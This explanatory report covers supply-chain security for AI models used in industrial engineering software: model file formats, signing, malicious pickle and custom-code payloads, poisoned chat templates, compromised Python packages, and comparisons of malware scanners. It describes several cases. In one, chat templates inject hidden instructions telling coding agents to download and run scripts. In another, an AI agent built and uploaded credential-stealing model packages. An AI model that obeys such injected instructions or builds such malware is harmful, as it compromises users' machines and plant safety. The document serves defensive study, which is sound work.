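# Supply-chain security for AI models in industrial engineering software: provenance, signing and runtime protection

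## What an AI model consists of and where engineering software uses it

Supply-chain security for AI models covers a model's whole path, from the people who train it to the machine that runs it. A buyer wants to know who made the model, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is safe to load, and what it does once it runs. These questions now matter in practice at factories, power stations and waterworks, where engineers program controllers and plan maintenance with software that increasingly contains a model. The vendor has often built that software on someone else's model.

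An AI model is a large mathematical function. During training, a computer adjusts the function's numbers until its outputs fit many examples, and the final numbers are called the model's weights. A language model takes in text and returns text, including program code. A predictive model takes in data such as a series of sensor readings and returns a forecast or a warning. Users receive both kinds of model as files.

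### The files in a model package

The weights take up nearly all the space in a model package, but a language model also needs other files to run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a downloadable language model, comes as 37 files totalling about 30 GB.

| Part | In NVIDIA's package | What it does | Data or executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ten files, 30.4 GB | hold the learned numbers | data |
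| Configuration | `config.json`, 1.8 KB | gives the number of layers, vocabulary size and similar settings | data |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, 16.3 MB | cuts text into numbered pieces the model can process | data |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, 10.3 KB | arranges instructions and messages into one text for the model | executable |
| Model code | three Python files, 95 KB | builds the layers and helps to read the output | executable |
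| Checksums | `checksums.blake3`, 3.3 KB | lets a recipient check files for changes | data |
| Documentation | README and four notes, about 80 KB | describes the model for human readers | data |

The executable part is only about 105 KB of the 30 GB, but it matters because it can run on the user's machine when the model loads. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers, a widely used library, first reads the configuration, then uses modelling code to build a model filled with random numbers, and finally replaces those numbers with the real weights. The library supplies the modelling code for common designs, but the code for a custom design comes from the package, and the user has to permit this by setting an option named `trust_remote_code`. NVIDIA (2025) includes that option in its instructions for an earlier model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, so an engineer who follows them runs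 NVIDIA's Python on the machine.

Chat templates contain code, though people tend to think of them as formatting. Hugging Face's *Template writing* describes them as templates in Jinja, a language with Python-like code. The template for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 loops over the conversation, looks for a keyword that switches the model's visible reasoning on or off, and adds instructions whenever the model has tools to call. Editing the template changes the model's input on every request without changing its weights.

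Model weights can be treated as pure data only if their file format cannot also hold code. The safetensors format, which NVIDIA uses, was designed to exclude code. The older pickle format can store it alongside the weights.

Many packages also contain an adapter, a small trained correction to the base model. Retraining all of a large model's weights for a special purpose is expensive, so developers often train an adapter and leave the base model unchanged. LoRA is the common method. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) explains that a layer with a LoRA adapter computes *Wx + BAx* instead of *Wx*, where *W* is the frozen weight matrix and *B* and *A* are two thin trained matrices.

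The adapter file contains only *B* and *A*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16, where *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many.

An adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that loading it onto another version gives undefined behaviour, and that no package manager enforces the pairing. They also separate files by whether a reviewer can read them and work out what they will do. This is possible for scripts, templates and configuration files, but not for weights or adapters, whose behaviour lies in millions or billions of learned numbers. This distinction matters more than the one between data and code, because a file that contains only data and cannot run a command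 on the computer can still make the model write bad control code.

### From producer to plant

NVIDIA, the producer of Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, trained the model between June and August 2025 on about twenty trillion tokens (word fragments). Some of the later training text came from other producers' models, including DeepSeek R1 and several Qwen models. On 18 August, NVIDIA released the weights for anyone to download, which makes this an open-weight model. The distributor is Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a website where anyone can publish or download models.

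Intermediaries may then convert a model and republish it. For example, the Hugging Face user dominguesm published converted copies of an NVIDIA model in *NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-GGUF*, with files that range from 5 GB to 17.8 GB. The smaller files are quantized, meaning that they store each weight less precisely to save memory. All the files carry NVIDIA's model name, although NVIDIA did not make any of them.

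The next link is the software vendor. Rockwell Automation (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was fine-tuning (further training) the same NVIDIA model with data from the assistant in FactoryTalk Design Studio, its software for programming controllers. The fine-tuned model is meant to run on operator panels, desktop machines and servers, including at sites with no outside connection. In the announcement, Rockwell names the base model, which many vendors do not do, but does not state which copy it started from or how it checked that copy. The plant that buys the software is the last link and deals directly only with Rockwell.

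Chains like this are common. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and could trace a parent for about 750,000. The family tree they built from those contains 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters and 124,908 quantized copies. Its links are based on what uploaders declared in the tags and descriptions on the models' pages. The pages of the remaining 1.8 million models give no usable parent, either because the model is original or because the uploader may have left the field blank.

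The software around the model has a supply chain too. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for collecting data, training models and serving them, and found that they depend on 11,508 other packages.

### Where models sit in a plant

Industrial engineers usually describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery up to the business offices. The lower levels are operational technology (OT), computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* sorts AI applications by the same levels. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in December 2025.

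| Purdue level | What is there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | sensors, actuators | source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | control-room systems, operator panels | early signs of equipment trouble |
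| 3: site-wide supervision | production management, stores of historical data | maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | office and corporate systems | language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Engineering assistants don't fit this division neatly. Rockwell has announced a language model for operator panels, which are level 2 equipment. An assistant that writes control code can also affect levels below the one it runs on. It may run on an office network, but its code ends up in a PLC at level 1, where it opens valves and starts motors.

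One example is the Eigen Engineering Agent, which Siemens (2026) put on sale at the Hannover trade fair on 20 April. It connects to TIA Portal, the company's software for setting up automation projects. Siemens says the agent carries out whole tasks, such as PLC coding, building operator screens and configuring devices, and checks its own results before an engineer sees them. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, also lists repairing compile errors and setting drive parameters. By Siemens' own figures, work is two to five times faster with the agent than by hand. Over 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot, so the product is well past the demonstration stage.

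It is harder to find out which models these products use. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a Siemens analyst's slides on an assistant for the same software, shows a coordinating program that passes requests to separate language models labelled only "XY" and "YZ". Siemens processes the customer's input for this assistant in the cloud. A buyer of such a service never holds the weights and cannot inspect or fingerprint them, whereas a buyer of an offline model such as Rockwell's has the files on a server and can check them. The same slides present Design Copilot NX, which answers questions about mechanical designs and helps to change them, so the question also arises outside control code.

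### How a plant differs from an office

Physical safety and uninterrupted operation come first in a plant, whereas the usual concern in an office network is that someone will steal or destroy data. An administrator can disconnect an office computer on suspicion alone, but disconnecting a controller in the middle of a chemical reaction may be more dangerous than leaving it connected. CISA and its partners judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

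Plants keep controllers and machinery for decades, and much of the older equipment lacks the computing power and standard data formats that AI software needs. A model bought with such equipment may still be in use after its producer stops supporting it or goes out of business. Control loops have strict timing limits, so a security check that adds a delay can cause a fault. Changes are rare because each one needs testing and often a planned shutdown, so a fix that an office would install overnight may wait months.

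Many plants also separate their control networks from the office network and the internet. This keeps many attackers out, but every model and update must be brought in through a controlled transfer or carried in by hand, and servers inside cannot use an outside service to check whether a file is still trustworthy.

### Digests, signatures, certificates and attestations

Cryptography makes it possible to check files without an outside service. As a toy example, suppose a weights file holds only the numbers 4, 2 and 7.

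A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Suppose a file contains the numbers 4, 2, 7, and a toy rule multiplies the first by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, then adds the results. The digest is 4 + 4 + 21 = 29. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the digest becomes 31, which reveals the change. The toy rule is weak because a forger could find another file with the same digest, such as 6, 1, 7, in seconds. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce digests so long and scrambled that nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one.

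A digest helps only if the recipient got the correct value from somewhere safe. An attacker who can replace the file can often replace the digest beside it. A *digital signature* solves this with a pair of keys. The vendor keeps a private key, here the number 27, and publishes a public key, here the pair 55 and 3. To sign, the vendor raises the digest to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder: 29 becomes 39. To check, anyone raises 39 to the 3rd power, which gives 59,319, and divides by 55. The remainder is 29, the digest of the genuine file. The altered file has digest 31, so the check fails, and without the private key the attacker cannot make a signature that fits 31. (In the toy, anyone can work out the private key, because 55 is obviously 5 times 11. Real keys of this type rest on numbers hundreds of digits long, which ordinary computers cannot split in any useful time.)

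The plant still needs to know whose public key it is. A *certificate* is a statement such as "the key 55, 3 belongs to this vendor", signed by an authority whose key the plant already trusts.

An *attestation* applies the same method to a statement about an artifact, such as "the file with digest 29 passed our test on 3 May", signed by the tester. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is true. Cesarano and Monperrus make a similar point about digests, which authenticate a weights file but do not show how it was trained.

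Signatures and digests apply to exact files, not to model names. The version history of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists five versions of the model, each marked as signed, at 18, 30 or 59 GB depending on numerical precision. A digest of the 59 GB version cannot verify the 18 GB one.

### DevSecOps and a running example

DevSecOps means building security checks into every stage of developing, delivering and operating software, instead of leaving them to a review at the end. For a model, checks run automatically whenever someone downloads, fine-tunes, packages or installs it, and a failed check stops the next step.

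A fictional vendor will serve as the running example. It sells an assistant that writes code for programmable logic controllers. The vendor downloaded an open-weight base model from a hub as a single 16 GB file, which holds 8 billion weights at two bytes each. It then trained a 100 MB adapter on its own library of controller programs and delivers both with a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template.

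A chemical plant buys the assistant. Its control network has no internet access, so a technician carries the package in on a drive and installs it on a server beside the engineering workstations. An engineer describes a pump sequence in words, and the assistant returns code, which the engineer reviews and loads into a controller. The plant stops for planned maintenance once a year. It has a contract with the vendor, but none with the hub or the producer of the 16 GB file.

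## How a downloaded model can attack the machine that loads it

In the running example, the vendor's developers load the 16 GB base model first, and the chemical plant's server loads the finished package much later. Each time, a program called a loader opens the files and rebuilds the model in memory. An attacker who controls part of the package can use that step to run commands on the machine, or can change the answers users later get from the model.

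### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, long relied on it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loader carries them out in order. Some objects need a function call to rebuild them, so a file can name a function and the values to pass to it, and pickle doesn't restrict which function. If the file names one that runs operating-system commands, the command runs while the weights are loading, before anyone uses the model.

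*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a file of this kind that someone uploaded on 27 March 2026 under the name of a well-known Chinese model. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanners missed the file, and it stayed up until a researcher reported it three days later. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described the same method in two LoRA adapter files that ran shell commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Small adapters therefore need the same checks as large base models. Hugging Face had already flagged the adapters' repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

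The safetensors format prevents this attack because its files contain no instructions for a loader to carry out. Each file has a header that lists the shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. For older pickle files, PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting limits what the file can rebuild.

It is hard to tell how widely safe formats are used. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that only 6.6% of models use safetensors. They credit the figure to a 2025 analysis of two million Hugging Face models by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, and do not measure it in their own tables. The figure also covers all models, used or unused, so it may be a poor guide to the popular ones that a vendor would start from.

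### Code that the loader is told to trust

When a user turns on `trust_remote_code` for a model with a custom design, the Transformers library imports the package's Python files named in the `auto_map` entry of the configuration file. Importing a Python file runs it with all the rights of the person who started the program. Siddiq and colleagues read several hundred developer discussions and found that many users thought the option only let the library read descriptive data.

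Safetensors doesn't prevent this attack, because the code is in a separate file from the weights. The most reliable defence is to choose a model whose architecture the library already supports and leave the option to run the model's own code off. Otherwise, someone has to read the Python code and pin the download to the exact revision they reviewed, so that later changes on the hub can't reach the machine.

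ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that JFrog Security Research reported on 24 November 2026. A new account uploaded a fake Llama model containing a credential-stealing program. The package attempted the attack through custom code, two pickle files and a hostile chat template at once. The program collected passwords and access tokens from the server's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that model servers have good reason to contact.

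JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the package. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run triggered the program, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, released a second model with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model, but disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. JFrog found no outside victim. PyTorch 2.6 and later would have blocked the pickle files because `weights_only` is on by default, and Transformers would have confined the template by default. Neither default protects a user who has switched on `trust_remote_code`.

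Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom loading code on five hubs. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had it. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub have only 42 repositories between them, and all 42 had it. Across the five hubs, 46,097 repositories had custom loading code. The counts are based on tags and file names, so they may include some models that would load without the code.

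A vendor may well encounter custom code more than 1.74% of the time. Almost two thirds of the Hugging Face repositories that use it are for text generation, and they include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. The instructions for Rockwell's NVIDIA base model also turn on the option to run custom code.

The same study found little clearly hostile code. YARA, a tool that searches for known malware patterns, matched files in 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories. But 82.5% of the matches were to a signature for JT, a file format for 3D engineering models, and the next most common matches were to signs of virtual machines. Other tools mostly found careless programming, such as unsafe use of pickle. The study is good evidence of how much unreviewed code runs when people load models, but only weak evidence of how much of it is malicious.

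### Ordinary features of model and data formats

Some frameworks let a saved model contain executable code. Keras, another library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that can hold any Python function. A loader that restores the layer also restores its function, which an attacker may have written. Siddiq and colleagues cite a 2024 security advisory on Lambda layers as evidence that any format mixing data with executable logic carries this danger. The safetensors format does not support storing such functions.

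Datasets can exploit ordinary features in the same way, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. According to the security company Elastic, a malicious dataset abused the hub's processing system, first using a feature of a data format to make the loader disclose files from the server, then using a template to run the attacker's code. Hugging Face saw no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hubs and loaders also have bugs. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports one that let malicious models run code.

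### Poisoned chat templates

A chat template is code, so an attacker can abuse it in two ways. One is to break out of the template language and gain access to the computer. Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment that blocked JFrog's example attack, but inference servers that use plain Jinja remain vulnerable.

The other way uses only the template's normal features to add instructions that the model reads and the user never sees. The company Pillar Security demonstrated this in July 2025. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that Fogel and colleagues later measured the attack on 18 models and four inference engines. Some of their templates stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared in the conversation.

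An assistant that writes control code would be an awkward place for this. Suppose that a template, whenever a request mentions a pump, adds an instruction to leave out the cut-off that stops the pump running dry. The weights are genuine and their digest matches. The engineer receives tidy code with one protection missing and has to notice the gap in review. (This example is hypothetical. The attackers in the reported cases wanted control of computers.)

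No weight format prevents attacks through the chat template. GGUF, a format common for running language models on ordinary computers, stores the template inside the model file, and safetensors packages usually keep it in a separate text file. Templates are short enough for a reviewer to read or compare with the producer's original. The reviewer should take the template from the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

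### Data hidden after the weights

A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that give the position and size of every block of weights. Loaders read those ranges and ignore anything after the last block, so an attacker can append a whole program to the file without changing how the model works. The program does nothing until something extracts and starts it.

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project and found two malicious models published by an account named Mir2k. Both had been altered so that they no longer gave their usual refusals, and each had a Windows program behind the weights that gives an outsider control of the computer. On the day of the scan, Mir2k rewrote both chat templates to instruct the models to begin every answer with a line of commands. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack the program.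 ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies from before that date contain the program but not the instruction. Anyone who had read the template a day earlier would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

A second account, timdedid, had three models with poisoned templates and no hidden program. When a user typed "What is", the template produced an instruction for any coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script, without anyone having to copy anything.

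These five were the only malicious models that the scan found. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November: the two Mir2k models 1,488 and 458 times, and the other three 482 times in total. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and one person may account for several. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so it found about one malicious repository in 45,000.

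Safetensors prevents data from being hidden this way, because its loader rejects any file that the listed blocks do not fill exactly. For GGUF, Düzgün's tool gguf-radar can rebuild a file without the extra bytes and leave the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a new digest, so a signature on the original file will no longer match.

### Compromised software packages

Even if a model is clean, an attacker can compromise the machine that loads it through the software around it. Python's installer, pip, fetches packages from a public index called PyPI and normally takes the newest version unless the developer has pinned an older one. Anyone who gains the right to publish under a trusted package's name can therefore put code on many machines within minutes.

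The most consequential recent case is the compromise of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many different language models in the same way. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts its downloads at over 95 million a month. The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build software. Akamai reports that on 19 March 2026 a group named TeamPCP used a stolen access token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub. Projects that ran the add-on risked exposing their own credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM compromise to a token exposed in this way.

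On 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, 13 minutes later, 1.82.8. The second version added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It stole cloud credentials, server keys and database passwords. The security firm Integrity360 reports that researchers noticed the malware only because a bug made it copy itself until their system crashed. PyPI blocked the package at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first malicious release. According to lilMONSTER, a security consultancy summarising PyPI's report, the malicious versions of LiteLLM and a second package, Telnyx, were downloaded more than 119,000 times, and 40 to 50% of users had not pinned a version.

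LiteLLM's developers responded with a new release system that, according to their *Security Update* (2026), has isolated environments and stronger security checks. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers got through again in October, using stolen GitHub login tokens to push and approve malicious packages on PyPI and Docker, a system for distributing ready-to-run software.

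Attackers compromised other official packages the same year. On 30 April someone used a compromised publisher account to release two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the code collected developers' credentials and published more infected packages. In November attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, and Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* found that the malware also ran every time Python started.

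A safer weight format does not prevent any of this. Pinning each package to an exact version and digest stops new malicious releases from arriving automatically, but this protects the machine only if the pinned version is sound. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews them and updates the pin.

### What the counts mean for an industrial buyer

A chemical plant is unlikely to install an "uncensored" model from an unknown account, so Malspark's figure of one in 45,000 does not measure the plant's chance of infection. The figure is also a minimum, because a scan detects only what it was designed to detect. Siddiq and colleagues mention an earlier project, MalHug, that identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

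Choosing models with familiar names gives less protection than it seems to. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reported a copy of an OpenAI release that had a nearly identical description but included a script that installed malware. The copy was among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer suspected that the attackers had inflated the download count and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the page were fake. A buyer should reach the model through a link on the producer's own site and ignore the popularity figures.

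A buyer who does that avoids impostors but still depends on the producer to keep its account secure. The malicious models described here came from new, obscure or imitation accounts, whereas the package attacks came through the official channels of LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning and Microsoft, which a careful vendor would have trusted. For an industrial buyer, the package attacks seem to be the more pressing danger.

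The plant's isolated network limits the damage, because malware on a server with no outside connection cannot send stolen passwords anywhere. But the vendor's build machines are usually online, and they hold the credentials for releasing the product. If an attacker steals those credentials, as happened to LiteLLM through Trivy, the next malicious file could reach the plant on the technician's drive, under the vendor's name.

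## How well scanners detect malicious models

The vendor in the running example can scan the 16 GB base model before its build machines load it, and the chemical plant can scan the finished package before the technician installs it. A scanner looks for malicious content by reading the files or by running them on an isolated machine. Most scanners, and most tests of them, deal with pickle files, because nearly all the malicious models found so far use that format.

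Buyers are more likely to meet pickle in older models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the popular Hugging Face repositories checked in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. A vendor that picks a recent language model can usually avoid pickle, but a plant with an older predictive model may not be able to.

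### Lists of forbidden functions

The simplest scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them. They check the name of every function the file would import against a list of dangerous functions, such as the one that runs operating-system commands. ModelScan and PickleScan, two free tools, work this way and usually take no more than a few seconds per model. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded files.

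No list can name every function an attacker might use. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) inserted malicious code into 1,000 harmless models and triggered it through obscure PyPI packages instead of the usual functions. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 44 of the 1,000. Both tools caught every model when the inserted code came from known malicious models. Ordinary antivirus software is no substitute for these tools. The researchers uploaded five malicious models to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs at once, and none of its 64 scanners flagged any of them.

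The lists also cause false alarms because some of the functions on them have legitimate uses. Attackers use `getattr`, which looks up a named part of an object, to reach dangerous functions. But Qin and colleagues found that YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, uses it to fetch an ordinary part of its detection layer. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't tell these uses apart, so it either flags both or misses the attack.

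### Lists of permitted functions

The opposite approach is to list what a model may do and block the rest. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting uses a short, fixed list. It is safe but strict, and loaded only 157 of 252 benign models in a test by Kellas and colleagues. Their tool, PickleBall, builds a separate list for each library from that library's source code.

PickleBall lists the names that a file may import and the functions that it may call. It starts from the class, or type of object, that the user expects the file to contain. It reads the definition of that class, then the definitions of the types of all its parts, and continues until it finds nothing new. If a class has its own function for rebuilding an object, PickleBall adds that function to those the file may call. The list of names is much longer than the list of functions. For YOLOv11, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries.

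PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader and checks each instruction against the lists. If the file refers to a name that is not on the lists, the loader inserts a dummy object and stops only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when the unlisted item is, for example, a leftover training setting.

In the test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 benign models. The share of benign models that loaded varied greatly between libraries. All 76 models from one text library loaded, but only 15 of the 51 YOLOv11 models did, mostly because their files refer to the same functions under inconsistent names. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. An attacker might still build something harmful from permitted functions, though nobody has yet reported such an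 attack.

### Recording what a model does

A model that steals a password file has to open the file and send its contents somewhere, however well the attacker has disguised the code. Both steps require system calls, which are requests to the operating system. An analyst can therefore load the model on an isolated machine, record its system calls and look for suspicious ones.

Malicious models are hard to detect from system calls because harmless models make them too. Loading one model in PyTorch can produce thousands of calls, mostly from the library or the graphics driver. An earlier tool, ModelTracer, raised an alarm at any of four particular calls. It missed 40 of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall test, partly because it ignored file reads and writes.

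*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which identifies which system calls come from the model. It first identifies the file format and prepares a dummy input, such as a random image for a vision model. It then replaces the functions that load and run models with wrappers that record a label before doing the same job. When a program calls PyTorch's loading function, for example, the wrapper stores an identifier and the word "loading" under the number of the current thread, a single line of execution within a program. For each system call, a small monitor inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, looks up the thread and attaches its label. Any thread or program that the thread starts inherits the label. ModelShield can therefore trace a command shell back to the model file that opened it, even through several processes.

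Next, ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 attack patterns. It separates calls made during loading from those made during inference, when the model answers a request. Each pattern is a sequence of steps. In one pattern for stealing credentials, the model opens a private login key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data to it. ModelShield can also check that the steps belong together, for instance by comparing the number of bytes read with the number sent. Without such checks, a harmless file read followed by an unrelated download could look like theft.

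### Results on the shared test set

Ali and Case ran seven tools on the files that Kellas and colleagues had assembled.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | permitted functions, one list per library | 84 | 0 | 51 |
| ModelScan | forbidden functions | 75 | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | mainly forbidden functions | 79 | 5 | 16 |
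| Fickling | permitted functions, one short list | 2 | 82 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | forbidden functions and known vulnerabilities | 82 | 2 | 91 |
| DynaHug | learned counts of system calls | 84 | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | patterns of system calls | 47 | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 files in the malicious set. Of these, 23 ran without doing any harm: 16 only printed a message, four wrote a harmless file, and the other three did nothing that affected the machine. Four more failed because of coding errors or missing files. Five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught all five after Ali and Case installed the packages. Four targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. The last file contained no malicious code and was in the set by mistake.

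Many of the payloads were harmless demonstrations, which affects how to interpret recall, the share of malicious files that a tool catches. ModelShield's recall is 56% on the original labels. Excluding the mislabelled, harmless and broken files leaves 56 malicious ones. ModelShield caught 47 of these (84%), or 52 (93%) with the missing packages installed.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same files in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* and moved 21 of the harmless or broken ones to the benign group. This improves the results of tools that watch behaviour and worsens those of tools that block unexpected code. ModelTracer's share of missed files falls from 47.5% to 28.8%, while PickleBall's share of wrongly blocked files rises from 20.5% to 26.5%.

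The original labels seem more useful to a buyer deciding which models to admit. A producer has no good reason to ship weights that run a command to print a message, and an attacker could easily replace that command with a harmful one. There are only four Windows files, but they matter to a plant because engineering workstations usually run Windows.

Fickling's result should be treated with caution. Ali and Case found that the tool crashed on many files, whereas Digregorio and colleagues used an earlier version to block malicious files at load time and found that it missed none, though it also blocked 96 benign files.

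### Disguised attacks and public models

Recording behaviour helps most when the attacker has disguised the code. Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of evading scanners, and ModelShield caught all of them. Fifteen replace a forbidden function with an equivalent one, ten pack the file so that scanners may be unable to open it, and four abuse ordinary features of TensorFlow, another library for building models. Of the 25 in the first two groups, ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19.

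None of these four tools could handle compressed Joblib files. Joblib is commonly used to save models built with scikit-learn, a library for smaller predictive models, so this gap could affect maintenance software. The 25 disguised files all had the same simple purpose, to read a private login key. The test therefore shows that ModelShield can detect disguised attacks, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect attacks triggered by a particular date or input.

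Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 12 of them, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six and part of a seventh.

Few of the 41 malicious models look like real attacks. Thirty-one have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 35 had no downloads when ModelShield found them. Ali and Case describe two as real malware: the fake Qwen2 model from March and the malicious LoRA adapter. Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, again including two that were real malware.

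ModelShield itself found the 41, so they don't show what it missed. A separate check on 10,000 models gives some idea. The static scanners, which read files without running them, raised a total of 565 alarms. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. A buyer who wants to catch as much as possible therefore needs both kinds of scanner.

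File size also limits what scanners can examine. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but Ali and Case set a limit of 5 GB per file. With that setting, it could scan the vendor's 100 MB adapter but not the 16 GB base model.

### Other ways to judge behaviour

DynaHug, the tool by Nambiar and colleagues, learns how often each system call occurs while benign models load, then flags any model whose counts are unusual. On its developers' own data, it wrongly flagged one of 2,025 benign models and detected 2,011 of 2,025 malicious ones. The developers had made nearly all of the malicious models by inserting payloads into harmless ones.

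Yet in Ali and Case's test, DynaHug flagged all 336 files. The test put DynaHug at a disadvantage, because Ali and Case used a version trained on text-generation models, and the test set includes many image and speech models. Nambiar and colleagues intended a separate version for each task. But Nambiar and colleagues also note that the recordings vary with the machine, so a buyer would probably have to retrain the tool on its own equipment and measure the false alarms there.

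RE-MOAT, by Digregorio and colleagues, flags any action that is not on a human-reviewed list of permitted actions. To build the lists, they ran about 1,600 benign models, recorded what each library did to the machine while loading or running them, and checked every new kind of action by hand. The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries for each combination of library and phase. RE-MOAT loads all the necessary software in advance and starts recording just before the model loads. An experienced analyst needs one or two days to add a new library.

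RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks that its makers tried, without any rules written for those attacks. It also flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This is much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than ModelShield's zero false alarms out of 252, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1%. Nobody inspected the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. The study also left out 10,815 files that needed extra software to run.

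DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, examines how a pickle file uses functions. It simulates loading the file and records a placeholder for any import or call outside a safe list instead of running it. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies them as normal loading or an attack. This lets it accept YOLO11's use of `getattr` while rejecting a file that uses the same function to reach a command shell.

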